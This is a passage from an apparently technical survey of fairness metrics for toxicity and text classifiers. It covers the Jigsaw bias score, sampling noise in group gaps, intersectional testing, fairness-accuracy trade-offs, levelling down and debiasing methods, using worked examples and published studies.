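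final score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × M₋₅(subgroup AUCs) + 0.25 × M₋₅(BPSN AUCs) + 0.25 × M₋₅(BNSP AUCs).

Each M₋₅ is the generalized mean, at p = −5, of nine AUCs, one per identity. Subgroup AUC measures how well the classifier separates toxic from non-toxic comments about the identity, a low BPSN AUC points to false positives, and a low BNSP AUC points to missed abuse. The nine identities were women, men, Black people, white people, Christians, Muslims, Jews, gay or lesbian people, and people with a mental illness. Hanu notes in *unbiased toxic roberta* that the evaluation included only identities with more than 500 examples in the test data. That excluded transgender people, although Khan found that comments about them had the highest toxic ratio of any gender category in the data.

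Three-quarters of the score depends on the group AUCs, but in practice the incentive to be fair was weaker than that share suggests. At p = −5 the worst group dominates the mean only if it is far behind, and AUCs tend to be high and close together. If eight identities had an AUC of 0.95 and one had 0.88, the ordinary average would be 0.942 and the p = −5 mean 0.940. If this pattern held for all three kinds of AUC, raising all three by one point for the weakest identity would add about 0.12 points to the final score, while raising the overall AUC by one point would add 0.25.

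The formula also uses the group AUCs themselves rather than the gaps between identities, so a model that gets better at recognising toxicity everywhere raises all four terms even if those gaps stay the same.

### Did the contest make models fairer?

In *Conversation—AI*, a slide presentation by Jigsaw, Vasserman reports that more than 3,000 teams entered the contest and that the winners used BERT models and weighted their training data by identity. Contestants would have had little reason to weight by identity if the contest had been scored on overall AUC alone.

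The final scores were very close. The best was 0.94734, and clist.by's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) lists 0.947 for fourth place, 0.942 for 208th and 0.936 for 628th. The top entries were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Hanu's single model, later released for public use, scored 0.93639, which would have ranked several hundred places below the winner.

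A combined score like this can't show how much of a lead came from fairness. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, compared ten models on the contest's training data and reported the two parts of the score separately. Five of them appear here. A GRU is a type of neural network that reads a text word by word, and attention lets it give more weight to particular words.

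| Model | Overall AUC | Subgroup AUCs, p = −5 mean |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.9488 | 0.8999 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9635 | 0.9212 |
| Two-way GRU | 0.9637 | 0.9319 |
| Two-way GRU with attention | 0.9697 | 0.9325 |
| Multi-task model | 0.9709 | 0.9407 |

The ten models ranked in nearly the same order on overall AUC and on the group average. Only the two-way GRU moved by more than two places, from eighth on overall AUC to fourth on the group average. For ordinary models, then, the group average added little information beyond overall AUC.

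Vaidya and colleagues got more encouraging results from the multi-task model, which they trained to predict both whether a comment is toxic and which identities it mentions. They also tripled the weight of harmless comments that mention an identity. The model beat the best standard model by 0.0012 on overall AUC and by 0.0082 on the group average, so most of its advantage was on comments about identities. A metric that includes group scores can show this kind of improvement, which would barely change overall AUC.

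Vaidya and colleagues report gains of 3% to 5% in subgroup AUC for comments about homosexual, Black, Muslim and Jewish people. Gains of that size for four of the nine identities should have raised the average by more than 0.0082, so the model may have got worse on some of the other five.

The average can also be good when one group's score is very bad. A p = −5 mean of 0.94 could come from nine identities at 0.94, or from eight at 0.96 and one at 0.84. Worst-group results suggest that this is a real danger with these comments. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, includes a version of the same data and scores accuracy separately for each combination of identity and correct label. A standard DistilBERT model was right on 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the worst group's loss, raised worst-group accuracy to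 70.0%. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a quickly trained classifier did worst on harmless comments that mention Black people. It got 44.0% of them right, so it flagged more than half.

Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the classification threshold, which was fixed here, so a different threshold might have narrowed the gaps. None of these models won the contest, so the results show that a good average can hide gaps between groups, but not that the winning entries had such gaps.

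Nobody ran the same contest without the group terms, so there is no direct test of whether the metric made models fairer. But it did make identity bias part of a standard comparison, and *MAFIA* (2024) still used it five years later to show that a debiased model improved on BERT. MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on Kaggle contests, includes this one but changes what the metric measures. Its grading script, *grade.py*, rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUCs, which makes each AUC equal to balanced accuracy. The resulting scores depend on a threshold of 0.5 and aren't comparable with the contest's.

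### The margin of error of a gap

All of these rules treat the group scores as exact, but each score is an estimate from a limited number of texts. Classifiers A and B were tested on 50 toxic comments that mention the group and 100 that do not. For a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ texts, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

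A catches 90% of the toxic comments in both sets, so its measured gap is zero. The formula gives 1.96 × √(0.0018 + 0.0009), or about 10 percentage points, so this result is compatible with a true gap of 10 points in either direction. The small group accounts for two-thirds of the uncertainty, so collecting more comments about everyone else wouldn't help much.

B's gap in false positive rates is better supported. The test has many more harmless comments, 150 about the group and 700 others, and the gap is 32 points, plus or minus about 8. That is enough to detect B's fault, but the test is too small to establish that A has none.

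Margins of error shrink slowly because they are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. To measure a gap in true positive rates to within 2 percentage points, when the rates are near 90%, a benchmark needs about 1,700 toxic comments from each of the two sets being compared. If 25% of the comments about a group are toxic, the benchmark needs nearly 7,000 comments about that group. Jigsaw's minimum was 500 examples per identity, counting both toxic and non-toxic comments.

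Noise of this size can reverse a conclusion. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, trained 200 DistilBERT models to predict occupations from biographies, 50 at each of four sample sizes. Each sample had the same mix of genders and occupations, and the researchers held back 30% of it for testing. With samples of 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, most models recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, but some did the opposite. A sample of 10,000 contains 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test set, so recognising one more woman raises the recognition rate for female surgeons by 6 or 7 percentage points. The models also had different training data, which caused some of the variation.

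Jourdan and colleagues recommend demographic parity for small datasets because its gaps varied much less than those in true positive rate or precision. This stability is less of an advantage than it seems, because a stable measure isn't necessarily informative. In a test set of 3,000 biographies, the models labelled about 41 people as surgeons, so the share labelled "surgeon" is tiny for both genders and the gap between the shares has little room to vary.

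### More groups, larger gaps

With two groups, noise makes the gap look too large about as often as too small, at least if the true gap is large and is reported with its sign. With many groups, the largest measured gap tends to be too large, because it usually belongs to a group whose result was worse by chance. Adding groups makes such a result more likely.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six common ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest gap, the average gap and the variance. In simulations, all six overstated the true differences. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for every group, and a benchmark divides 5,000 texts evenly among them. A standard approximation gives the difference one should expect between the best and worst measured group:

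| Groups | Texts per group | Typical error in a group's accuracy (standard deviation) | Expected best–worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 500 | 1.8 points | 6 points |
| 20 | 250 | 2.5 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 100 | 4.0 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5.7 points | 28 points |

The true difference is zero in every row. The expected difference grows partly because the groups get smaller and partly because there are more of them. With 50 texts per group, it would be 13 points for five groups and 28 for a hundred.

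A benchmark that divides texts into 40 languages and 15 age bands would tend to show more unfairness by language than by age, even if the model were equally fair across both. Comparing two models on the same groups is safer, since noise inflates both scores. But if both models are nearly fair, most of the difference between their scores may be chance.

The variance has the advantage that one can calculate the inflation exactly:

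expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' sampling variances.

In the last row of the table, each group's sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which is also the expected measured variance for a perfectly even model. Subtracting the average sampling variance removes the inflation. Statisticians have used this correction since 1954.

A confidence interval needs more care because the usual method, the bootstrap, adds a second layer of sampling noise to the one already in the test results. The bootstrap draws new samples from those results many times and recalculates the score each time. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, the ordinary 95% interval for the variance never contained the true value, zero. Lum and colleagues derived a "double-corrected" version that subtracts both layers of noise, and its intervals contained the true value 93%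 to 99.7% of the time, depending on the scenario.

They then tested a model that predicts income from census data. Its true positive rate seemed to vary by both race and age before the correction, but the intervals included zero after it. This does not show that the model was fair, because the smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, and a test with so few people could miss a large difference.

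### Intersectional groups

An intersectional group, such as Black women or elderly Muslims, combines attributes. A classifier can look fair on each attribute separately and still treat the combinations unequally. Suppose it wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments about Black women and white men but 10% of those about Black men and white women. If there are equally many harmless comments about each of the four groups, the false positive rate is 20% for each gender and each race.

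Noise distorts results most when there are many groups and some are small, as in intersectional tests. Five racial categories and eight age bands make 40 groups, and adding two genders makes 80. In the census data, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and age contain only one person.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the smallest group in which a test could detect discrimination. They compared the share of unfavourable decisions in a group with the share elsewhere, at the usual 5% significance level. If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, at least 6 decisions in a group of 10 must be unfavourable to count as evidence of discrimination. If 50% are, at least 9 must be. If 90% are, a group with fewer than 35 members cannot provide such evidence, even if every decision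 in it is unfavourable.

Benchmarks have several ways to deal with small groups, all with drawbacks. Jigsaw left them out, which keeps the score stable, but Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Another method multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A gap of 50 points for 1% of people then counts as 0.5, while a gap of 2 points for half the population counts as 1, so the far more severe gap affects the score less.

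Ferrara and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a significance test that adapts to group size. It uses a standard formula for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. A small gap in a large group can then count as a violation even when a larger gap in a tiny group does not. If 40 groups are tested at the 5% level, about two will fail by chance, so testing many groups requires a stricter cut-off.

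A pass or fail for each group still does not rank models. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the test into a score called the "significant excess", which is the distance between zero and the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. The final score is the average excess over all groups. For classifier B's 32-point gap in false positive rates, the ordinary confidence interval formula gives a range from 24 to 40, so the excess is 24. Classifier A's excess is zero.

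This prevents a benchmark from penalising a model for noise, but it also makes a model look fairer on a smaller test. With a quarter as many comments and the same error rates, B's margin would double to about 16 points and its excess would fall from 24 to 16, even though B had not changed. Groups with few texts will tend to score zero however badly the model treats them. The measure can compare models on the same test set. A benchmark that uses it should also publish each group's size and interval, so that readers can tell a group with no sign of unfair treatment from one with too few texts to reveal it.

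## When fairness costs accuracy and when it does not

Papers on fair classification often treat three separate claims as one when they assume that a developer who wants a fairer model must accept a less accurate one.

1. A fairness rule lowers the best accuracy that any classifier could reach.
2. A debiasing method, meaning a change to a model's data, training or outputs intended to reduce differences between groups, lowers that model's accuracy.
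3. More accurate models are less fair.

A fairness rule may limit the accuracy of the best possible classifier even when a debiasing method makes a mediocre classifier both fairer and more accurate.

### What a fairness rule costs the best classifier

On a fixed set of labelled texts, a fairness rule can never raise the best achievable accuracy, because it only restricts which classifiers are allowed. How much it lowers that accuracy, if at all, depends on the rule.

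In the invented test set of 1,000 comments, 50 of the 200 comments that mention the group are toxic (25%), and so are 100 of the other 800 (12.5%). A perfect classifier flags only those 150 comments. It satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds, so neither rule requires giving up accuracy.

Under demographic parity, the classifier must flag the same share s of each set. If s differs from a set's base rate, the classifier must make at least enough mistakes in that set to cover the difference:

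errors ≥ 200 × |0.25 − s| + 800 × |s − 0.125|.

For s between 12.5% and 25%, the right-hand side is 600s − 50, which is smallest at s = 12.5%, where it equals 25. Outside that range it is always greater than 25. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity therefore makes at least 25 errors and can be at most 97.5% accurate. In general, the lowest possible error rate for two groups under demographic parity is the smaller group's share of the texts multiplied by the difference in base rates, here 0.2 × 0.125 = 2.5%.

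To reach this minimum, the classifier must flag only 25 of the 50 toxic comments about the smaller group. Satisfying demographic parity with the least loss of accuracy here therefore means letting through half the abuse aimed at that group.

A training target that includes demographic parity can favour this outcome. Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, describe a way to choose the worked examples that go into a language model's prompt. Their method minimises

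E = α × error rate + (1 − α) × difference between the groups' shares of positive labels,

where the user sets α between 0 and 1. They call zero the ideal value, but no classifier can reach it when base rates differ. With α at 0.5, the perfect classifier scores 0.0625 on the invented test set, while the one that misses half the abuse of the group scores 0.0125 and wins. Even so, Chhikara and colleagues report better accuracy and better fairness than their baselines for four language models, which predicted income or reoffending from personal records. Both can improve at once when a model starts far from the limit.

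Equal opportunity also lowers accuracy when the text alone is not enough to determine the label. Suppose that 30 of the 50 toxic comments about the group are obvious and the other 20 are indistinguishable from 30 harmless ones, perhaps because their meaning depends on an earlier post. All the remaining comments are easy to classify. The most accurate classifier lets the 50 ambiguous comments through and makes 20 errors, but its true positive rate is 60% for comments about the group and 100% for other comments. Flagging all 50 raises the group's rate to 100% and the number of errors to 30. The classifier could instead lower the other rate to 60% by missing 40 toxic comments elsewhere, for a total of 60 errors. Flagging all 50 is therefore the most accurate way to equalize the rates, but it reduces accuracy by one percentage point and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless comments about the group.

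This loss of accuracy disappears as prediction approaches perfection. The loss from demographic parity instead grows, from zero for a classifier that never flags anything to 2.5 points for a perfect one.

### Whether more accurate models are less fair

A mathematical argument supports the third claim. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) studied models trained for accuracy alone. They proved that as a model's scores approach the best possible ones, the scores more strongly violate two fairness criteria, independence (the equivalent of demographic parity for scores) and separation (the equivalent of equalized odds). In many settings, ordinary training produces scores that are calibrated within each group. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibrated scores cannot also be balanced across groups when base rates differ and prediction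 is imperfect. Improving a model therefore moves its scores toward the best possible ones, which themselves have gaps between groups.

How much this matters for text depends on how fully the text determines the label. If the text determines it completely, the best possible score predicts the label perfectly and so satisfies separation. The experiments described earlier are also weak evidence against the claim, since among the toxicity models that Baldini and colleagues tested, larger ones tended to have slightly smaller gaps. The claim is therefore false as a general rule about text classifiers, but it may be true of a particular task or part of one model's training.

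Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, observed such a stretch. They tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9b, an open language model, from different points in its training. They gave the model sentences about two people with different occupations and asked for the gender of one of them, with the options "male", "female" and "not specified". They then measured how far the model's probabilities were from the correct answer and compared the results for "male" and "female".

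After about 80,000 training steps, the model got better and more confident where the right answer was "male", and the gap between the two answers widened. Stopping then would have reduced the gap from 0.73 to 0.05, which Patel and colleagues describe as a 92.5% gain in fairness. It would also have lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, by 1.7%.

The two figures come from different tasks, so the apparently excellent trade-off between fairness and accuracy does not show how much accuracy a classifier would lose on its own task if training stopped early. The five repetitions changed only the order of the answer options, so the turning point may be specific to one training run. Patel and colleagues add that stopping early works around the bias without removing it, and could worsen biases other than gender bias.

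### When the labels are wrong

All these accuracy losses were calculated as if the labels were correct. Suppose instead that prejudiced annotators labeled 50 comments about the group as toxic when only 25 of them are. The true base rate is then 12.5% for both sets of comments. A classifier that flags only the 125 truly toxic comments satisfies demographic parity and makes no mistakes, but it scores 97.5% against the annotators' labels. A classifier that reproduces every label scores 100%, but its true accuracy is 97.5%. The numbers are the same as in the proof above, but the fairer classifier is now also the more accurate one.

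Wick, Panda and Tristan argue in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then test those models as if the labels were correct. In experiments with controlled amounts of bias, Wick and colleagues found that fairness could often improve accuracy once the evaluation accounted for the bias. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, objected that all the data were synthetic. The reviewer also saw a critical limitation in the proposed training method, which learned partly from unlabelled examples and assumed those examples were fair.

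*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion by treating the available data as a distorted version of some ideal data. It proves that there are always ideal distributions on which one classifier is both optimally fair and optimally accurate, even though the same classifier shows a trade-off on the distorted data. The proof cannot establish that the real world matches one of these distributions. In toxicity detection, base rates may differ because people really do direct more abuse at some groups.

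Real data with two sets of labels are better evidence. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for debiasing methods, includes a dataset on school performance that has both biased and less biased labels. The researchers trained models on the biased labels and averaged results over five random splits. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the less biased ones. The ranking of methods also changed, with those that had the best trade-off on the biased labels doing worse on the less biased ones. This is only one dataset, however, and it concerns school performance, not the toxicity of texts.

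Debiasing recovers accuracy only if it corrects the kind of bias that is present. *How to be fair?* (2024) distinguishes label bias, where examples have the wrong labels, from selection bias, where the dataset contains too many or too few examples of some combinations of group and label. It notes that in Wick and colleagues' experiments, every fairness-aware model failed under selection bias except the one that also used unlabelled data. Reweighing, which makes rare combinations count for more in training, corrected selection bias but not label bias.

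Toxicity datasets probably have label bias. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) used an older dataset of 24,783 tweets, in which annotators marked 96% of tweets in African American English as toxic, compared with 75% of the others. Software guessed the dialect of each tweet, which adds more errors. Measuring how much of the difference is due to prejudice would require a second, more careful set of labels.

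### When the test repeats the training data's pattern

Even with correct labels, the accuracy that a classifier appears to lose by being fair depends on the mix of texts in the test set. For example, a sentiment classifier might be trained on tweets in two dialects, with 80% of the happy tweets in the first dialect and 80% of the sad tweets in the second. An ordinary classifier would learn to use dialect as a clue, and might get 90% of the tweets that fit this pattern right but only 60% of those that don't. A debiased classifier that ignores dialect might get 80% of both kinds right.

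| Test set | Ordinary classifier | Debiased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the training data (80% fit it) | 84% | 80% |
| Dialects balanced (50% fit it) | 75% | 80% |

Debiasing costs four points of accuracy on one test and gains five on the other, although neither classifier has changed.

Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, trained a language model to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with and without debiasing. They scored fairness by how close the true positive rates were for African American and standard English. The five debiasing methods they plotted raised the fairness score from about 63 to between 85 and 87 out of 100. All five reduced accuracy on a test set with the same imbalance as the training data but increased it on a balanced test set.

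Which test set is more informative depends on the data the classifier will be used on. If a company's users write happy tweets mostly in one dialect, the imbalanced test set better predicts overall accuracy. If that pattern is an accident of how researchers collected the tweets, a classifier can score well on the imbalanced set by using dialect to guess sentiment, which will fail on later data. When a paper reports results on both test sets, readers can decide which set is closer to their own data.

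Kuzmin and colleagues also measured how debiasing affects a model's uncertainty estimates, which accuracy does not capture. Many systems pass their least certain predictions to a person, which works only if those predictions are the ones most likely to be wrong. On occupation prediction with an imbalanced test set, two debiasing methods lowered accuracy by just 0.9% and 1.5% in relative terms. But they caused increases of more than 25% and 34% in a measure of the errors that remain as the least certain predictions are passed on. For a platform with human moderators, that could matter more than the lost accuracy. A simple reweighting method avoided this problem on the same task while improving fairness.

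### Too little data or too little tuning

Some trade-offs between fairness and accuracy are real for the current model but avoidable with more work. If a classifier has seen few comments about a group, a developer can narrow the gap between groups by giving those comments extra weight in training, but this somewhat lowers accuracy on other comments. Collecting more comments about the group may narrow the gap without that loss. On Jigsaw's comments, Baldini and colleagues found that the gap kept shrinking with more training data after accuracy had levelled off.

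More examples of the same kind do not always help. In the hypothetical case of the 50 ambiguous comments, the classifier still could not tell them apart after training on a million more like them. It would need new information, such as the post that each comment replies to. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* derives conditions under which actively collecting data can ease the trade-off.

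Poor tuning of an ordinary model can hide the accuracy lost to debiasing. Suppose an ordinary model is 86% accurate because its developer chose bad training settings. The developer then adds a debiasing method, searches for better settings and reaches 88%. Debiasing seems to have improved accuracy, but the ordinary model might have reached 90% with the same search, in which case debiasing lowered accuracy by two points. Kuzmin and colleagues guarded against this by tuning the ordinary models for accuracy before tuning the debiasing methods.

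### Levelling down

Most group fairness scores do not show whether a gap closed because the worse-served group got better results or because the better-served group got worse ones, the problem of levelling down. Classifier B could reach equalized odds in either way:

| Version of classifier B | False positive rate, group | False positive rate, others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 4% | 90% |
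| Better for the group | 4% | 4% | 94.8% |
| Worse for the others | 36% | 36% | 67.6% |

The true positive rate stays at 88% for both sets of comments. Both repaired versions have a perfect fairness score, but one prevents 48 wrongful flags and the other adds 224.

A drop in accuracy reveals levelling down in this example, but levelling down doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Suppose B's developer replaces a random half of its predictions with "harmless". The gap in false positive rates falls from 32 points to 16, and accuracy falls only from 90% to 87.5%, because most comments are harmless anyway. But the classifier now catches 44% of toxic comments instead of 88%. Someone who saw only the accuracy and the gap might think the change worthwhile.

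Lees, Balashankar and Subramanian (2019), in *What is Fair?*, warn that requiring equal performance can degrade results unevenly when a dataset is skewed, creating a new form of bias. They propose choosing, from the outcomes in which no group could do better without another doing worse, the one closest to equality.

Toxicity classifiers have levelled down in practice. Gupta and colleagues trained models to pursue overall accuracy and equal accuracy across dialects at the same time. Training works by making small changes to a model's parameters and following those that reduce a number called the loss. Accuracy is hard to use as a loss because a tiny change usually alters no predictions. They therefore used the squared difference between the two groups' average prediction losses, which responds to every change, and let the developer choose its weight. A 2022 version of the paper, with an earlier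 form of this loss, reports accuracy for each dialect:

| Model and aim | Overall | Standard English | African American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, accuracy only | 89.97% | 92.12% | 86.24% | 5.88 |
| CNN, equal accuracy only | 87.35% | 87.48% | 87.13% | 0.35 |
| BERT, accuracy only | 92.03% | 94.27% | 88.13% | 6.14 |
| BERT, both equally | 91.76% | 92.42% | 90.62% | 1.80 |
| BERT, equal accuracy only | 91.50% | 91.54% | 91.45% | 0.09 |

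The CNN, an older type of neural network, closed its gap mostly by getting worse on standard English, where it lost 4.6 points. It gained 0.9 on African American English. BERT gained 3.3 points on African American English and lost 2.7 on standard English. The two results look about equally good if only the gaps are compared.

The labels cast doubt on BERT's apparent success. Only 302 of the 9,027 tweets in African American English are labeled harmless. BERT wrongly flagged about 13% of these, adding about 0.4 points to its 11.9% error rate on the dialect. Nearly all its other errors were tweets that annotators labeled toxic and BERT did not flag, so it had to flag more of them to become more accurate on the dialect. If annotators were too quick to call the dialect offensive, the "fairer" model reproduces their prejudice more closely.

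In testing, the false positive rate for African American English fell from 13.3% to 8.8%, while the rate for standard English rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. But the test set was only a fifth of the tweets and held about 60 harmless ones in African American English, so the improvement amounts to about three fewer false positives.

Such scores can be very misleading. Suppose a platform flagged every tweet in African American English and used BERT's original predictions for the rest. By the dataset's labels, accuracy would rise from 92.0% to about 95.1%, and the gap between dialects would shrink from 6.1 points to 2.4. The platform would seem both more accurate and fairer while silencing everyone who wrote in the dialect. Because such a simple rule beats BERT, we also know that the model was well short of the best accuracy possible on these labels. The researchers had trained only its final layer,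 so the small loss of accuracy for fairness in the table is a result about this model, not about the limits of the task.

### Debiasing that barely changes the model

A debiasing method can also preserve accuracy by having very little effect. *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP* (Lalor, Yang and colleagues, 2022) was an early large test of methods that alter a model's word representations or the text it learns from. It compared models before and after debiasing on ten tasks, including detecting hate speech and predicting people's anxiety or skill with numbers from their written answers. It considered up to five attributes at once (gender, race, age, income and education). One measure was the largest difference between any group's true positive rate and the overall rate.

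| Task and model | AUC before | AUC after | Largest gap before | Largest gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.94 | 0.94 | 17 points | 17 points |
| Skill with numbers, BERT | 0.75 | 0.75 | 30 points | 32 points |
| Anxiety, BERT | 0.74 | 0.74 | 9 points | 8 points |
| "Thinking" personality type, RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.58 | 21 points | 17 points |

The gaps in the table are for the combinations with the most attributes. Lalor and colleagues conclude that the methods generally preserve predictive power but cannot effectively reduce bias on the tasks. In the last row, however, debiasing removed most of the model's ability to predict the trait.

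The methods mainly targeted gender, so they had little chance of removing differences due to age or income. Gender gaps were already small. For skill with numbers, BERT's largest gap was 3 points for gender alone and 30 for all five attributes together. Chance may explain part of this increase, since noise inflates the largest gap in intersectional tests. The finding also fits an earlier report by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues of a weak link between bias in word representations and errors on tasks. It is poor evidence that models can become fairer without losing accuracy, since most of these models kept their accuracy because debiasing left their predictions nearly as uneven as before.

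### Setting the balance during training

Methods that act on the classifier's own errors have larger effects, and developers who use them need a way to balance accuracy against fairness. Minimising a weighted sum of a prediction loss and a fairness loss gives them only limited control over this balance, because a small change in the weights can shift the model from one extreme to the other.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, propose a method called CPT. The developer specifies a ratio between the fairness and accuracy losses, and CPT first trains the model until it is near that ratio. It then looks for parameter changes that reduce both losses while keeping the ratio close to the target. Each training step uses a small batch of texts, which may contain none about some groups, so CPT averages over recent steps to keep those groups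 represented. It also ignores the model's smallest parameters, whose contribution is mostly noise.

The test used Jigsaw's toxicity comments, with groups defined by race. The gap in the table is the sum of how far each group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates.

| Allowed ratio of fairness loss to prediction loss | Weighted sum: accuracy | Weighted sum: gap | CPT: accuracy | CPT: gap |
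|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 74.8% | 7.4 | 73.2% | 7.9 |
| 1 to 1 | 74.4% | 5.9 | 72.1% | 3.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 74.1% | 5.1 | 70.8% | 2.6 |
| 1 to 3 | 50.8% | 0.1 | 69.8% | 2.6 |

The weighted sum lost little accuracy until the last step, where it produced a model that is almost perfectly fair because its predictions are guesses, a complete case of levelling down. CPT changed more gradually. From the first row to the third, it lost 2.4 points of accuracy while cutting the gap by two-thirds.

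CPT's control over the trade-off did not always give it better scores. In the first row, the weighted sum beat CPT on both accuracy and fairness. With a 1 to 1 ratio, a version of CPT without the averaging reached 71.6% accuracy with a gap of 1.7, beating the full method's three fairest settings on both scores. Du and colleagues used four random seeds, so some of these differences may be noise.

The choice of fairness loss matters too. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues compared their new loss with two others, designed to equalise true positive rates and false positive rates respectively. An ordinary BERT classifier was 88.8% accurate on the tweets, with an accuracy gap of 5.9 points between dialects. On news comments it was 84.7% accurate, with a gap of 3.9 points between comments about men and those about women. All three losses narrowed both gaps and lowered overall accuracy. The new loss narrowed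 the gaps by 0.9 and 1.5 points more than the true-positive loss did, with the same overall accuracy. But only the new loss was built to reduce accuracy gaps. A developer concerned about wrongful flags would need to compare false positive rates instead.

### Adjusting the outputs of closed models

Developers who use a commercial language model through its maker's servers cannot retrain it this way. They can ask it in the prompt to treat groups equally, but the effect varies with the wording. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, instead adjust the model's answers afterwards:

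1. Prompt the model for the probability of each label and, separately, for the probability that the text belongs to or mentions each group.
2. Correct these probabilities using a set of examples with known labels and groups.
3. Train a small classifier on the corrected probabilities, subject to a fairness rule.

The language model does not change. Xian and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets. Two contain free text. One has biographies labelled by occupation, and the other has comments labelled for toxicity and grouped by the religions they mention. They compared the results with a simple form of levelling down, which replaces some of the model's predictions with a constant answer, as in the example where half of B's predictions became "harmless". Any useful method should beat this baseline, and the fair algorithms generally did. More capable language models also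 tended to allow better combinations of accuracy and fairness.

The method still needs labelled examples, but not many. On a dataset about income, it outperformed classifiers trained on the open models' internal representations when there were fewer than 1,000 examples. With more data, its performance levelled off and the alternatives did better, probably because a few probabilities leave out much of the model's information about a text.

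Having the model predict group membership usually helped, but not on either text dataset. It didn't help on the biographies because the occupation predictions already contained the information the fairness rule needed. A simple classifier could infer a person's gender from the probabilities of the 28 occupations alone, with a balanced accuracy of 88%.

### Objections to the idea of a trade-off

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that the usual framing of the trade-off rests on moral assumptions that researchers seldom examine. They list four: fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed, mathematical equality adequately models fairness, one can measure fairness and accuracy without regard to history, and collecting more data about marginalised people is a reasonable remedy. They argue that research built on these assumptions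 can make outcomes less fair even when researchers intend to help.

The evidence supports much of this. A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity, so this kind of fairness does not inherently conflict with accuracy. When researchers treat labels as facts and ignore how annotators produced them, a rule that silences a whole dialect improves both scores, as the tweets in African American English show. The objection to collecting data is harder to assess. More examples can reduce errors on comments about a small group, but the people in that group then lose privacy, and they may have good reasons to distrust whoever is collecting the data.

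A platform that has trained the three versions of BERT in the table above must still choose one of them or none. It helps to know that closing the first 4.3 points of the gap lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. This result comes from three models and one set of labels, so it does not show whether fairness and accuracy must conflict. Gupta and colleagues argue for measuring trade-offs because people often do not know what balance they want until they see what the available models can do.

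The measured trade-off between accuracy and the gap for those three models is little use until someone has checked the labels on the tweets in African American English. The platform would learn more from having annotators who know the dialect relabel the 302 tweets labelled harmless and a sample of the 8,725 labelled toxic than from adding another point to the trade-off curve.

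## Comparing and ranking models on both scores

If one model is both the most accurate and the fairest, a developer can choose it. More often, the most accurate model is not the fairest, and the developer needs a rule for weighing accuracy against fairness. Several reasonable rules are in use, and applying them to the same results can lead to different choices.

### The Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, write this formally. If Acc is accuracy and U is unfairness, model f dominates model g when

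Acc(f) > Acc(g) and U(f) ≤ U(g), or Acc(f) ≥ Acc(g) and U(f) < U(g).

One model dominates another if it is no worse on either score and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of available models that no other available model dominates. A developer can discard any model outside the frontier without deciding how to weigh fairness against accuracy, because another available model dominates it.

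*Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) compared four ways of weighting the training examples in Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies labelled by occupation. The gap in the table is the quadratic mean of the differences between men's and women's true positive rates across 28 occupations.

| Weighting of training examples | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight for the majority gender in each occupation | 79.3% | 7.9 |
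| More weight for the minority gender in each occupation | 79.8% | 6.9 |
| Equal weight for both genders within each occupation | 80.1% | 7.1 |
| Equal weight for every combination of occupation and gender | 72.1% | 6.1 |

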